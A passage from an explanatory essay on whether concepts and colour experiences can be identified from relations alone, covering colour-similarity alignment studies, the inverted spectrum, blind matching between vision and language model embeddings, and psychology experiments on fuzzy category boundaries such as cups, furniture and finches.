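The programme's main experiments avoid this difficulty because they don't use the lemma. *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) tested whether similarity ratings alone can match one group's colours with another's. The researchers used 93 colours, which make 4,278 pairs, and recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness. Participants rated pairs from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different), and the researchers could then average each pair's ratings within a group.

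They compared the resulting tables with a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. Let D_ij be the difference between colours i and j in one table, and D′_kl the difference between colours k and l in the other. The method looks for weights Γ_ik, which represent how strongly it matches colour i with colour k, that minimise the sum over all i, j, k and l of

(D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl.

A term is large if the method matches i with k and j with l even though the difference between i and j is much larger or smaller than the difference between k and l. The formula doesn't include the names of the colours.

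Suppose one person rates red and orange 2 apart, red and blue 6 apart, and orange and blue 7 apart. Another person rates three colours whose names we don't know, with X and Y 7 apart, X and Z 6 apart, and Y and Z 2 apart. If we match blue with X, orange with Y and red with Z, all the distances agree, so the disagreements sum to zero. If we swap red and orange, two pairs disagree by 1 each. But if the first person had rated blue, and the second X, 6.5 from each of the other two colours, the distances would still agree after the swap, and we couldn't tell which of Y and Z was red.

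*Is my "red" your "red"?* reports that similarity alone was enough to align participants who had typical colour vision with one another "correctly". The method failed to align colour-blind participants with them.

Four members of the team also tested OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023). They gave each model the colours as codes for their amounts of red, green and blue, and averaged its ratings over five runs. For comparison, they used two standard formulas for colour difference. RGB distance is the straight-line distance between two colours based on their amounts of red, green and blue, while the LAB formula takes more account of human vision.

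The search can get stuck on a matching that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so they ran it 500 times from random starting points and kept the matching with the smallest sum. They used the colour names only afterwards, to count how many colours the method had matched with themselves. A random matching would get one of the 93 right on average.

| Compared with the typical group | Correlation of ratings | Colours matched correctly | Matching rate |
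|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 of 93 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 of 93 | 11.8% |
| Colour-blind group | 0.57 | 7 of 93 | 7.53% |
| RGB distance | 0.60 | 5 of 93 | 5.38% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4 of 93 | 4.30% |

We need the colour names to calculate the correlation, because we compare each pair of colours with the same pair in the other table. The LAB formula has a higher correlation than GPT-3.5 but matches fewer colours. Matching is therefore a stricter test than correlation, though two tables with a low matching rate can still have something in common. GPT-3.5 tended to match colours with similar ones, and these matches count as errors in the matching rate.

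Both language models are now several generations old, and researchers have since applied the method to other subjects. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) compares people's emotional responses to videos with those of models that process both images and text. It first gives the two sets of similarities the same distribution, so that a general tendency towards high or low values doesn't affect the match. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison for people's judgements about images of objects.

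GPT-4's result supports the idea that a system can learn the pattern of human colour similarity largely from people's descriptions, though its training may also have included pictures. But it also makes the ratings weaker evidence about experience, because a system might produce them without experiencing colour. The researchers also note that their participants came from an English-speaking region and that GPT-4 probably learned mostly from English, which may have helped the two sets of ratings match.

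Group averages may also match even when individuals differ. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers collected judgements about 58 colours and fitted a separate three-dimensional colour space to each participant to find out whether individuals differ systematically.

### The inverted spectrum

Philosophers have long asked whether one person might see red where another sees green, even though both call tomatoes "red". David Chalmers describes a twin who is physically identical to him but has blue experiences where he has red ones, and red experiences where he has blue ones. Whether anyone could detect such an inversion depends partly on how symmetrical the colours are.

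If we represent a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, we can permute the three amounts in six ways, including the one that changes nothing. All six preserve the RGB distance between every pair of colours. Someone who knew all these distances, but no colour names, could not tell which corner of the space was red.

Asking the twins to imagine changing the colours they see would not help either. Suppose we ask both to turn red into green, green into blue and blue into red. The inverted twin learned "red" from blood, which gives him a blue experience, so he turns blue experiences into green ones, green into red and red into blue, the opposite rotation. Yet both twins will report that they did what we asked. Other changes, such as turning everything grey, treat the three colours alike, so the twins make them in the same way. In a perfectly symmetrical colour space, nothing either twin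 said would reveal the inversion.

Human colour experience is less symmetrical. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so exchanging them would change their similarity to white. The successful match between people with typical vision is good evidence that the ratings contain enough asymmetry to identify most colours. If exchanging red and green had left the ratings unchanged, the method could not have distinguished the correct match from one that swapped them. At least in this small domain, the defender of the relational view seems to be right that a rich web of relations has no symmetries.

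Similarity ratings can reveal one kind of colour inversion. Suppose people all have the same colour experiences, with the same felt similarities, but one person has them in response to different colours. When she sees colour i, she has the experience that others have when they see p(i). If others rate the difference between i and j as D_ij, she will rate it as D_p(i)p(j), provided she reports the similarities she feels. Some of her ratings will therefore differ from theirs, unless p is a symmetry of D, meaning that it leaves every rating unchanged.

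But she could instead have experiences that nobody else has, arranged in the same pattern, and all her ratings would agree with everyone else's. This is Newman's construction again, with experiences in place of the teaspoon and the wasp, and testing more colours would not rule it out. *New Scientist* called the colour study "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same subjective experiences of colour. IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* quotes and disputes that description. The study supports the narrower conclusion that people with typical vision judge colours in much the same pattern.

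Tsuchiya and Saigo discuss a similar objection about an unfamiliar creature called Karl. If we know only that his first experience is more like his second than his third, we can't tell whether he is experiencing reds, greens or smells. They reply that we can work this out from a large collection of relations, though not from three comparisons. That is plausible if colours and smells form different patterns, but we still couldn't distinguish colours from an unknown kind of experience with the same pattern.

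### Newman's problem for experiences

*Towards a structural turn in consciousness science* (Kleiner, 2024) compares a structure of experience to a map. A brief report might locate a person's experience within a known structure, much as a walker can find her position on a map by measuring the angles between three landmarks, although the walker has to recognise the landmarks to do this.

Kleiner, *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, applies this problem to what it means to say that experience has a structure. Researchers usually require that the members of the structure are felt qualities, such as colours, and that the relation between them exists. By Newman's argument, the second requirement is always met. When researchers study people, they can explain which relation they mean by asking how similar two colours look, but they may not be able to do this with animals or machines that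 don't share our language.

Kleiner solves this by requiring a felt quality that corresponds to the relation, such as the felt similarity of two shades. The two correspond if a change from one experience to another preserves the felt quality exactly when it preserves the relation. If pink beside red changes to pink beside green, and the relation holds for the first pair but not the second, the felt quality must disappear. An arbitrary list of pairs would normally fail this test, because no felt quality would be present for all the pairs on the list and absent for all others.

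This makes structural claims about experience substantial, much as Carnap's restriction to relations we can experience was meant to do. But because it doesn't name a particular felt quality, it doesn't identify one. If smells had a felt relation with the same pattern, the claim would be equally true of smells.

Kleiner believes his solution excludes any single relation that has no symmetries. This would be a problem for the colour experiments, which depend on a lack of symmetry. He answers that several relations can each have symmetries even if the whole structure has none, so researchers could treat each degree of similarity as a separate relation. But the exclusion doesn't seem to follow from his formal definitions. Among three greys, dark, medium and light, the relation "darker than" has no symmetries. Yet an experience can change from dark beside medium to medium beside light, and the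 relation holds before and after. The felt contrast can persist too, so the relation appears to pass his test.

In *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, Lyre (2022) proposes a different solution to the question of how structures in the brain can represent structures in the world. As Kleiner explains, Lyre follows Russell in holding that we can refer directly to some spatial and temporal relations, because our sense organs encode the same relations that hold between things outside us. This helps with "next to" and "before", and so with describing where a chair stands. It is less clear how it helps with colour, since the similarity of pink to red is neither spatial nor temporal.

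Lyre also holds that experiences are entirely relational, and rejects inverted qualia on that basis. If seeing red consists only of occupying a certain place in the pattern, then nobody could have a different experience in the same place. But defenders of the inverted spectrum deny that experiences are entirely relational, and matching people's ratings can't settle the dispute.

Scientists who compare experience with brain activity have to choose which relations to compare in each. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* answers Newman's objection by specifying these as felt similarity and the similarity of patterns of neural activity, but acknowledges that choosing a measure of neural similarity is difficult. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, argue that we also need to know what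 computation the activity belongs to, because this determines what its dimensions represent. If so, two brain areas could have the same pattern of distances between their states even if one represented colours and the other sounds.

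## Experiments that match concepts using relations alone

The colour experiments matched one group's colours with another's without using the colours' names. Researchers have tried the same with concepts such as animals, vehicles and household objects, first in simulations and then with neural networks that learned from text or photographs.

### Two simulated minds

The psychologists Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky (2002), in *Using Relations within Conceptual Systems to Translate across Conceptual Systems*, tested how well concepts could be matched between two minds without external grounding. They represented one mind's concepts as random points, then made a second mind by copying the points and shifting each slightly at random. Their algorithm, ABSURDIST, received only the distances between concepts within each mind.

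ABSURDIST keeps a score for every possible pairing of a concept in one mind with a concept in the other. The pairings "chair with X" and "stool with Y" strengthen each other if chair is about as far from stool as X is from Y. "Chair with X" and "chair with Y" weaken each other, because each concept should have only one match. The algorithm updates the scores repeatedly until one set of pairings dominates.

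It made more mistakes as the noise increased. When there was little noise, it generally did better with more concepts, even though the number of possible matchings grows from 6 for three concepts to over a trillion for fifteen. Each extra concept adds a distance that a wrong pairing would have to match by chance.

Goldstone and Rogosky also tried giving the algorithm one correct pair as outside information, which helped it match the other concepts. In the six-concept furniture category, for example, the relations allow us to exchange Chair and Armchair with Stool and Bar Stool, but once somebody points out which dot is Armchair, we can work out the other three. Goldstone and Rogosky therefore saw relations and external grounding as working together.

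Their second mind was a noisy copy of the first, so a correct matching was guaranteed to exist. There might not be one between the concepts of two real people, or between those in a text and a photo album.

### From scoring a match to finding one

Brett Roads and Bradley Love (2020), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, replaced the random points with embeddings. An embedding represents each item as a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar lists. One embedding came from words that occur together in text, and another from objects that appear together in photographs. For any proposed matching, they measured how strongly the similarities in one embedding correlated with those in the other.

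Matchings with more correct pairs tended to have higher correlations, and this tendency became clearer as Roads and Love added concepts or a third embedding based on sound. Concepts that children learn early were particularly easy to align. This is good evidence that text and photographs contain similar relations. But a tendency across many matchings doesn't guarantee that the matching with the highest correlation is the correct one, or that a learner could find it.

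Later work by Aho and colleagues gave a simulated learner some known word-image pairs. As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes the task, the learner sees two new words and two new images and has to decide which word goes with which image. It chooses the pairing that best preserves the similarities to concepts it already knows. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

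### Matching pictures to words blind

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, used no known pairs. For each class in their image datasets, such as cats or trucks, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of the images and, separately, a language model's embeddings of several short texts about the class.

Like the colour researchers, Schnaus and colleagues look for the matching with the least disagreement between the two sets of distances, but they require every image class to have exactly one partner among the named classes. Mathematicians call this a quadratic assignment problem. It is hard because how well the cat pictures fit the word "cat" depends on how all the other classes are matched. With ten classes, a computer can check all 3,628,800 matchings, but no known method solves every large problem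 efficiently.

They tested about thirty vision models and 27 language models. Most vision models did better than the 10% expected from guessing on two ten-class datasets. DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, did best, with up to 80% of classes correct on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CINIC-10 in the main comparison. They also ran several search methods on the same ten-class problem with one pair of models:

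| Search method | Average disagreement left | Classes matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 1.81 | 6.5% |
| Optimal transport | 1.31 | 33.5% |
| FAQ, a fast approximation | 0.55 | 38.0% |
| LocalCKA, which minimises a simpler measure | 0.53 | 18.5% |
| MPOpt | 0.33 | 94.0% |
| Their own method | 0.32 | 100% |

FAQ and LocalCKA removed most of the disagreement but still matched most of the classes incorrectly. A learner who stops at a fairly good fit may therefore end up with a very bad translation. This is a concern for larger vocabularies, where nobody can check every matching.

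For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues used a hundred classes from ImageNet and the hundred in CIFAR-100, which include chairs, couches, men and women. They found sets of fewer than about 40 classes that their method could match accurately. But they used the correct matching to select classes whose distances in pictures and text agreed well, so somebody who didn't already know the matching couldn't have chosen these sets. The sets are still informative about which relations pictures and text share.

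The experiment also starts with images that people have sorted into classes. Schnaus and colleagues partly removed this help by letting an algorithm group the CIFAR-10 images into clusters, which they then matched with the ten class names. The best combination of models labelled 51.1% of the images correctly. With ten clusters and ten names, each cluster still has exactly one partner, but Schnaus and colleagues don't expect every concept to have one. "Freedom of speech", for example, appears in text but rarely in photographs. They also warn that symmetries can make several matchings equally good.

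One test in the same paper suggests caution about what the agreement means. Shuffling more and more of the correct matching steadily lowered the agreement between pictures and text. A footnote reports that this also happens with networks whose weights are random. Some of the shared relations must therefore come from the pictures and texts themselves, or from how a network is built, and not from anything it has learned about cats.

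### Translating between text models

Relation-only matching has worked especially well when both systems represent text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates one text model's embeddings into another's without needing any text that both models have embedded. It maps both sets of embeddings into a common space and back out. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while vec2vec learns to make them harder to distinguish. Vec2vec also learns to preserve the similarities between texts, and to recover each original embedding after translating it into the other model's space and back.

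For some pairs of models, the translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Jha and colleagues could also match more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings perfectly. Someone who steals only a database of embeddings may therefore be able to translate them and recover private information about the documents.

This is impressive evidence that text models share a distinctive pattern of relations. But the translation can work without either model having a connection to the things its words refer to. Two of Bender and Koller's octopuses, tapping different cables, might learn to translate each other's predictions of messages about coconuts without ever having touched a coconut.

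Passing the round-trip condition also doesn't show that a translation is correct. Putnam's exchange of cats and cherries passes it, because exchanging them twice restores both. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) found that round trips were not a reliable sign of a correct translation in experiments with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break embeddings down into features. Making the translated embeddings as a group resemble the target group wasn't enough either. On real embeddings, their methods failed to match individual items without pairs, but using pairs for as little as 1% of the data fixed this, another case where a few anchors made a large difference. Their methods differ from vec2vec, so these findings don't refute its results.

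### Do models converge on one representation of reality?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues (2024) suggested why such matching might work. They proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, whether they learn from text, images or sound. Their main test starts with the correct pairs, unlike blind matching, and measures how well the relations agree.

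One experiment used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, a vision model picked out the ten most similar images, and a language model picked out the ten captions most similar to that image's caption. The score was the proportion of items the two lists shared, counting an image and its caption as the same item. More capable language models agreed more closely with vision models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with much larger collections. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 items and 0.8% in one of 15 million. The single nearest neighbour was the same for 5.8% of items in the small collection and 0.1% in the large one.

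A small collection may contain only one other car, so that car is the nearest neighbour of a car in both models. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it can be a caption about the same model of car. Both neighbours are sensible, but they don't match. Agreement between two vision models, by contrast, persisted as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share broad categories but arrange the members of a category differently. They also found that the benefit of stronger language models levelled off among recent ones, and that agreement fell when an image could have several valid captions.

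An overlap of 0.8% is still thousands of times what chance would produce in a collection of 15 million, so the models have something in common, but not enough to identify a particular picture from its neighbours. Agreement also stayed steady when Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhood to always be 1% of the collection.

### Local and global agreement

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem. Some measures compare the whole pattern of similarities instead of only the nearest neighbours, and these can be high even for unrelated models. Suppose two models give n items unrelated embeddings with d₁ and d₂ independent dimensions. If we add up the squares of all the covariances between the dimensions of the two models, the expected total is

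d₁d₂/(n − 1),

which is not zero. With more dimensions and the same number of items, there are more accidental correlations to add up. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best result, which favours deeper networks because they provide more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairs many times and repeating the comparison, including the search for the best layers. They count only the amount by which a real score exceeds what shuffled pairs usually produce. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall pattern disappeared. The models still matched on which items were near each other, but not on how far apart they were.

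This result seems to conflict with the finding that fine detail doesn't match because the two studies use "local" at different scales. Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of about a thousand are 1% of the collection, so the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues found may mostly be agreement about broad categories. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests describing what two models share by the whole set of tests they pass, instead of asking whether they have converged. That is a sensible way to treat "chair" too, since chairs might be closer to stools than to wasps in both pictures and text, even if the two differ on which of a thousand chairs are most alike.

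In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation of why neighbours can match when distances don't. They assume that each item has a small set of attributes, and that its embedding is roughly a weighted sum of one direction for each attribute. The attributes are the same in every model, but the directions and weights differ. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the similarity of two items is approximately the sum of the products of their weights for each attribute they share.

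For example, suppose a chair has a seat, legs and a back, a stool has a seat and legs, and a table has legs and a top. One model gives every attribute a weight of 1, while another gives legs a weight of 0.5. Leaving out the final rescaling of the embeddings, we get:

| Pair | Similarity in the first model | Similarity in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Chair and stool | 2 | 1.25 |
| Chair and table | 1 | 0.25 |

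The stool is the chair's nearest neighbour in both models, although the similarities differ considerably. Bangachev and colleagues found some support for this account. When they used sparse autoencoders to extract attributes from real embeddings, the attributes often matched better across images and text than the embeddings themselves did. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as we would expect if models estimate the attributes of rare words less accurately.

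The account relies heavily on the shared list of attributes. If it is right, models agree about chairs because chairs have seats and legs, and both photographs and text contain evidence of this.

### A theorem about two views of one world

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) gives conditions under which separately trained models must agree. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns from pairs of inputs that its developers have declared to be views of each other. It gives the two views similar embeddings, while a further condition prevents it from giving every input the same embedding.

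In their idealised setting, the world has finitely many states. A function g₁ turns each state z into a picture and another function g₂ turns it into a text, and neither function gives two states the same result. Let f₁ and f₂ be the embeddings that solve each model's training problem perfectly. Suppose that the developers pair up the same world states for both models, and that the best embedding is unique apart from rotations and reflections. Then there is a single embedding h of the world such that

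f₁(g₁(z)) = Q₁h(z) and f₂(g₂(z)) = Q₂h(z),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are rotations or reflections. The proof is short. Since g₁ and g₂ only relabel the states, both models are solving the same problem about the states, so they have the same solutions.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Both models must observe the same world, and each text must determine the state it describes, but "a chair by a window" fits many rooms. A later version of the theorem allows many texts for each state, but each text must still determine its state. Balestriero and LeCun also bound how far the embeddings can differ when the two models' pairs relate different states.

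The most successful text model in their experiments learned from pairs of captions that described the same image. On the original benchmark of 1,024 items, it shared on average 18.4% of an item's ten nearest neighbours with DINOv2, compared with 15.4% for a language model over 600 times larger. Even the higher figure is fewer than two neighbours in ten. The text model never saw the images, but its developers used them to decide which captions to pair, so the pairing gave the model some information about the images. Most of the captions also came from a program that processes images with CLIP, which was trained on captioned images.

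### Finding the rotation without pairs

When two embeddings agree up to a rotation, we still have to find the rotation. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the averages and covariances of unpaired data can't reveal it in their setting, much as a round cloud of points looks the same however we turn it. In a space with k dimensions, k suitable pairs are enough to find it. Without pairs, a method has to rely on finer irregularities in the two clouds.

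They tried this with GeoWarP, a newer method by Schnaus and colleagues that matches clusters in the two clouds and then refines a rotation. They gave it images from one half of a captioned collection and captions from the other half, so no image had its own caption in the text pool. They then tested the rotation on 40,504 new pairs. In the table, "wrong captions closer" is the average proportion of captions the method ranked above the correct one, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The other columns give accuracy at naming images, and "top five" means the right name was among the first five guesses.

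| Text model, matched with DINOv2 | Wrong captions closer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, top five | ImageNet-100, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA trained on captions of the same image | 0.018 | 86.0% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| JEPA trained on altered copies of one text | 0.026 | 78.1% | 55.3% | 46.7% |
| Next-word predictor of the same size | 0.287 | 25.5% | 19.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, a much larger language model | 0.018 | 83.4% | 61.7% | 47.6% |

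These results are much stronger than those of the first blind-matching experiments, because nobody had to sort the images into classes before fitting the rotation. Grouping captions by image helped but wasn't always necessary, since the model trained on altered copies of single texts also did well. But with a smaller collection of images and captions, only the JEPAs trained on captions of the same image did better than chance.

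A score of 0.018 means that, on average, about 730 of the 40,504 captions were closer to an image than its own caption. The method can usually find the right region of the text space without finding the right caption, which fits the evidence that pictures and text share mainly broad categories.

The search is also unreliable. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, ran it five times on each of 21 combinations of vision and text models, and it failed in 68 of the 105 runs. They counted a run as a failure if more than 5% of captions ranked above the correct one. They then combined the embeddings of seven vision configurations into one space and those of three text models into another, and matched the two spaces. None of the 105 matches failed. They could combine the models because all the vision models had processed the same images and all the text models the same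 texts.

This supports the defender's claim that richer relations make a match easier to find. The combined spaces were more alike than those of any single pair of models, perhaps because combining models reduced the peculiarities of each. But accuracy at naming images across ten datasets rose only from 10.9% to 19.6%.

### The world behind both systems

All these methods need the two systems to have similar patterns of relations, and in practice they do because both are learned from data about the same world. People photograph chairs next to tables and also write about chairs next to tables. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this cause with two artificial languages whose sentences share their abstract structure but use different symbols and low-level rules. Models trained separately on the two languages develop similar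 neighbourhoods in their middle layers, and the similarity weakens when the languages share fewer levels of structure.

Doshi and colleagues distinguish this similarity from alignment, in which a model represents both languages along the same directions, so that a rule learned for one works directly for the other. A single model trained on both languages developed alignment when its training data contained enough sentences that mixed the two. These mixed sentences seem to work rather like Goldstone and Rogosky's hints, because they put symbols from one language where symbols from the other would normally go.

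Ramidi and Scharp argue that the common pattern may reflect human brains, human environments on Earth or the algorithms that produce embeddings, rather than reality as such. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they bring similar interests to both choices. An intelligent species that never sat down might produce photographs and texts that matched each other well but contained no cluster for chairs.

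Researchers also need known labels to confirm that a match is correct. Yin and colleagues note that the quantity their search maximises can be high even when the image–text matches are wrong. They propose comparing a match with those found using other pairs of models, and this detected failures in their tests without labels. But agreement among models can't rule out a mistake they all share, and the researchers validated the check on data whose correct pairs they knew.

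A correct match can still be useful for connecting words to things. A robot's camera can link some states of its vision model to chairs, and a relation-only method might match those states with the word "chair" in a language model. The word would then be linked to actual chairs without anyone labelling examples. The camera would provide this link, and the relations would determine which word it goes with. If the camera were on Twin Earth, the word "water" could match pictures of lakes of XYZ just as well.

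Even when models have camera input, agreement between them doesn't fully determine what their states represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about causes. If a state usually occurs when a dog is present but also occurs when a horse is present in poor light, we need a reason to say that it represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, rather than that it represents either a dog or a horse in poor light. Two models could share this pattern exactly and match perfectly, and we would still need that reason. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the system uses the state for, since a state that guides a robot to sit down can succeed or fail in a way that a pattern of similarities can't.

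## How people draw the boundaries of everyday concepts

The matching experiments mostly started with pictures that somebody had already sorted into chairs, trucks and cats. Linguists and psychologists have studied how people sort things into such categories and whether everyone does it the same way. If they don't, a formalism that represents "chair" as one object with a fixed set of arrows describes at most one version of the concept.

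### Cups that turn into bowls

William Labov, an American linguist, published a well-known study in 1973 in which he showed people drawings of containers and asked them to name each one. People usually called a container a cup when it was about as wide as it was deep. As the containers got wider, more people said "bowl", but there was no width at which everybody switched.

Labov also asked people to imagine something in the containers. When they imagined mashed potato, they switched to "bowl" at narrower widths, although the drawings were the same. He built this into a definition. "Cup" clearly applies to a round container if the ratio of its width to its depth is within r_b of 1, where

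r_b = α₁ + α₂ + …

Each α is positive if the container has a particular feature, such as having one handle or being used for hot liquids, and zero if it doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a handle adds 0.3 and hot liquid adds 0.2. A container with a handle is then clearly a cup if it is up to 1.3 times as wide as it is deep, or up to 1.5 times if people drink coffee from it. Beyond that limit, Labov expected people to say "cup" less and less often as the container gets wider.

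The definition partly supports the relational view, because it depends on how people use a container as well as on the container's shape. But we have to measure the container and look inside it to apply the definition.

### What furniture has in common

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that the things a word applies to may have no feature in common, and may only resemble each other in overlapping ways, like the members of a family. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested this with 400 psychology students and six categories of 20 items each. The items for furniture, for example, ranged from "chair" to "telephone". Students had 90 seconds to list the features of each item they were given, and 20 students described each item.

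In four of the categories, only one feature applied to all 20 members, and in the other two, none did. The shared feature often applied to things outside the category as well, as "you eat it" does for fruit.

Rosch and Mervis then scored each feature by the number of members that had it, and each item by the sum of its features' scores. A chair scores highly if many other pieces of furniture share its features. These scores closely matched other students' ratings of how typical each item was, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for furniture and at least 0.84 for every category. The most typical members also had much more in common with each other:

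| Category | Features shared by the five most typical members | Features shared by the five least typical |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 36 | 2 |
| Clothing | 21 | 0 |
| Fruit | 16 | 0 |
| Furniture | 13 | 2 |
| Weapon | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 3 | 0 |

People who heard about the results often insisted that all furniture must have many features in common, even when they couldn't name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggest that these people were thinking of chairs and sofas and forgetting vases and telephones.

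This is good evidence that a pattern of relations between items and features predicts which items people find typical, but it doesn't show that membership is a matter of degree. Hampton (1998) points out in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* that a white-haired woman who bakes cookies is a more typical grandmother than one who doesn't, but any woman whose child has a child is a grandmother. To find out about membership, we have to ask people what belongs in a category.

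### Disagreements and changes of mind

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students to say yes or no to 540 pairs such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked again about a month later. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers the second time. They disagreed about whether bookends are furniture, and often changed their answers about such items.

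Of the 482 pairs Hampton reanalysed, 324 were borderline, meaning that between 5% and 95% of students had said yes to each one. This proportion overstates how common borderline cases are in daily life, because researchers choose such lists to include them. Still, the items didn't fall into two clear groups. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, describes another of Hampton's studies, in which people barely accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and barely rejected sponges.

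Hampton also found that typicality predicted about 86% of the variation in how many students said yes. After a correction for differences between the lists, the relation was

z = −2.91 + 0.57T,

where T is typicality on a ten-point scale and z converts to a proportion by the standard bell curve. An item with a typicality of 3 gets a yes from about 12% of people, one with 5.1 from half, and one with 7 from about 86%. There are exceptions. Students rated whales as fairly typical fish but mostly refused to call them fish, and they accepted refrigerators as furniture less often than the formula predicts.

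In *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) repeated the yes-or-no task with 60 students and eight categories. When asked again three to four weeks later, the students gave the same answer 90% of the time overall and about 82% of the time for items in the middle of the typicality scale. For those items, up to about 35% of students disagreed with the majority.

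We can use these two figures to estimate how much of the disagreement is mere hesitation. If every student had answered at random, with a 65% chance of giving the majority's answer each time, only about 55% of answers would have been the same on both occasions (0.65² + 0.35²). The actual figure was much higher, which means that many of the students who disagreed with each other had fairly stable opinions.

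Another of their experiments complicates the claim that membership comes in degrees. Forty students could answer "completely", "not at all" or anything in between. Even for middling items, they chose an intermediate answer only 25–30% of the time. So if half of a group calls a rug furniture, it doesn't follow that each person considers it half furniture. Anyone who assigns the number 0.5 to "rug" in a formalism has to specify whether it is a degree of membership or a share of speakers, because the two combine by different rules.

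### What the classification is for

The psychologists Nick Braisby and Bradley Franks argued that much apparent vagueness arises because experimenters don't say what the classification is for, so people imagine different purposes and may disagree. Someone designing the look of a living room might count a television as furniture, while someone planning the room's electrical sockets might not.

Hampton and colleagues tested whether students would categorize things more consistently if they knew what their answers were for. They told one group that the answers would serve a technical purpose, such as tax rules for furniture, and another that they would serve a practical one, such as a stock database for a department store. A third group was given no purpose. Disagreement with the majority averaged 18.0% in the technical group, 17.1% in the practical group and 18.6% in the group with no purpose.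 Giving a purpose didn't make students more consistent over time either. Each group had only 20 students, but the researchers calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a difference of five percentage points. When they had new students explain the purpose aloud before answering, disagreement in the technical condition rose to 21%.

Imagining a department store did change some answers. Students who did so were less likely to call refrigerators and telephones furniture, apparently because shops sell them in other departments. Disagreement about tools also fell, from 21% to 17%. Hampton and colleagues think the familiar setting affected the answers more than the stated purpose did.

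Other experiments they review found larger effects. After "The bird crossed the farmyard", people read "chicken" faster than "robin", although a robin is normally the more typical bird. Braisby and Franks found that people who took a sculptor's point of view gave more weight to appearance when deciding what to call an egg, which favours an Easter egg over a scrambled one. Taxonomists, landscape gardeners and park maintenance staff, all tree experts, sorted trees by similarity in quite different ways.

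The experts' sorting shows that the web of similarities among trees depends on what people do with them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to identify "oak" by its place in that web. We could represent the differences between the experts by giving each purpose its own web, with functors between them, but the department-store results suggest that many borderline cases would remain within each web.

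### How many versions of "finch" are there?

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the versions of a concept in a population. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave each of them one of ten animals or ten politicians. Someone given "finch" answered questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, with one question for each of the 36 pairs of the other nine animals. Participants saw each question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time. They also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

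The researchers then sorted people into clusters with a statistical model that favors having few clusters and having similar answers within each cluster, allowing for the inconsistency they had measured. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Depending on the word, two random people had a 14–70% chance of belonging to the same cluster for animals and a 13–33% chance for politicians.

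People didn't realise how often others disagreed with them. On average, they expected about two-thirds of people to agree with them, whether the true figure was near zero or 80%. Their guesses rose only for questions that almost everyone agreed on. Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019) had already reported this lack of awareness in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*.

In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two of the animals or politicians. Their answers formed similar numbers of clusters, 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians, which makes it less likely that the first result was a quirk of similarity questions.

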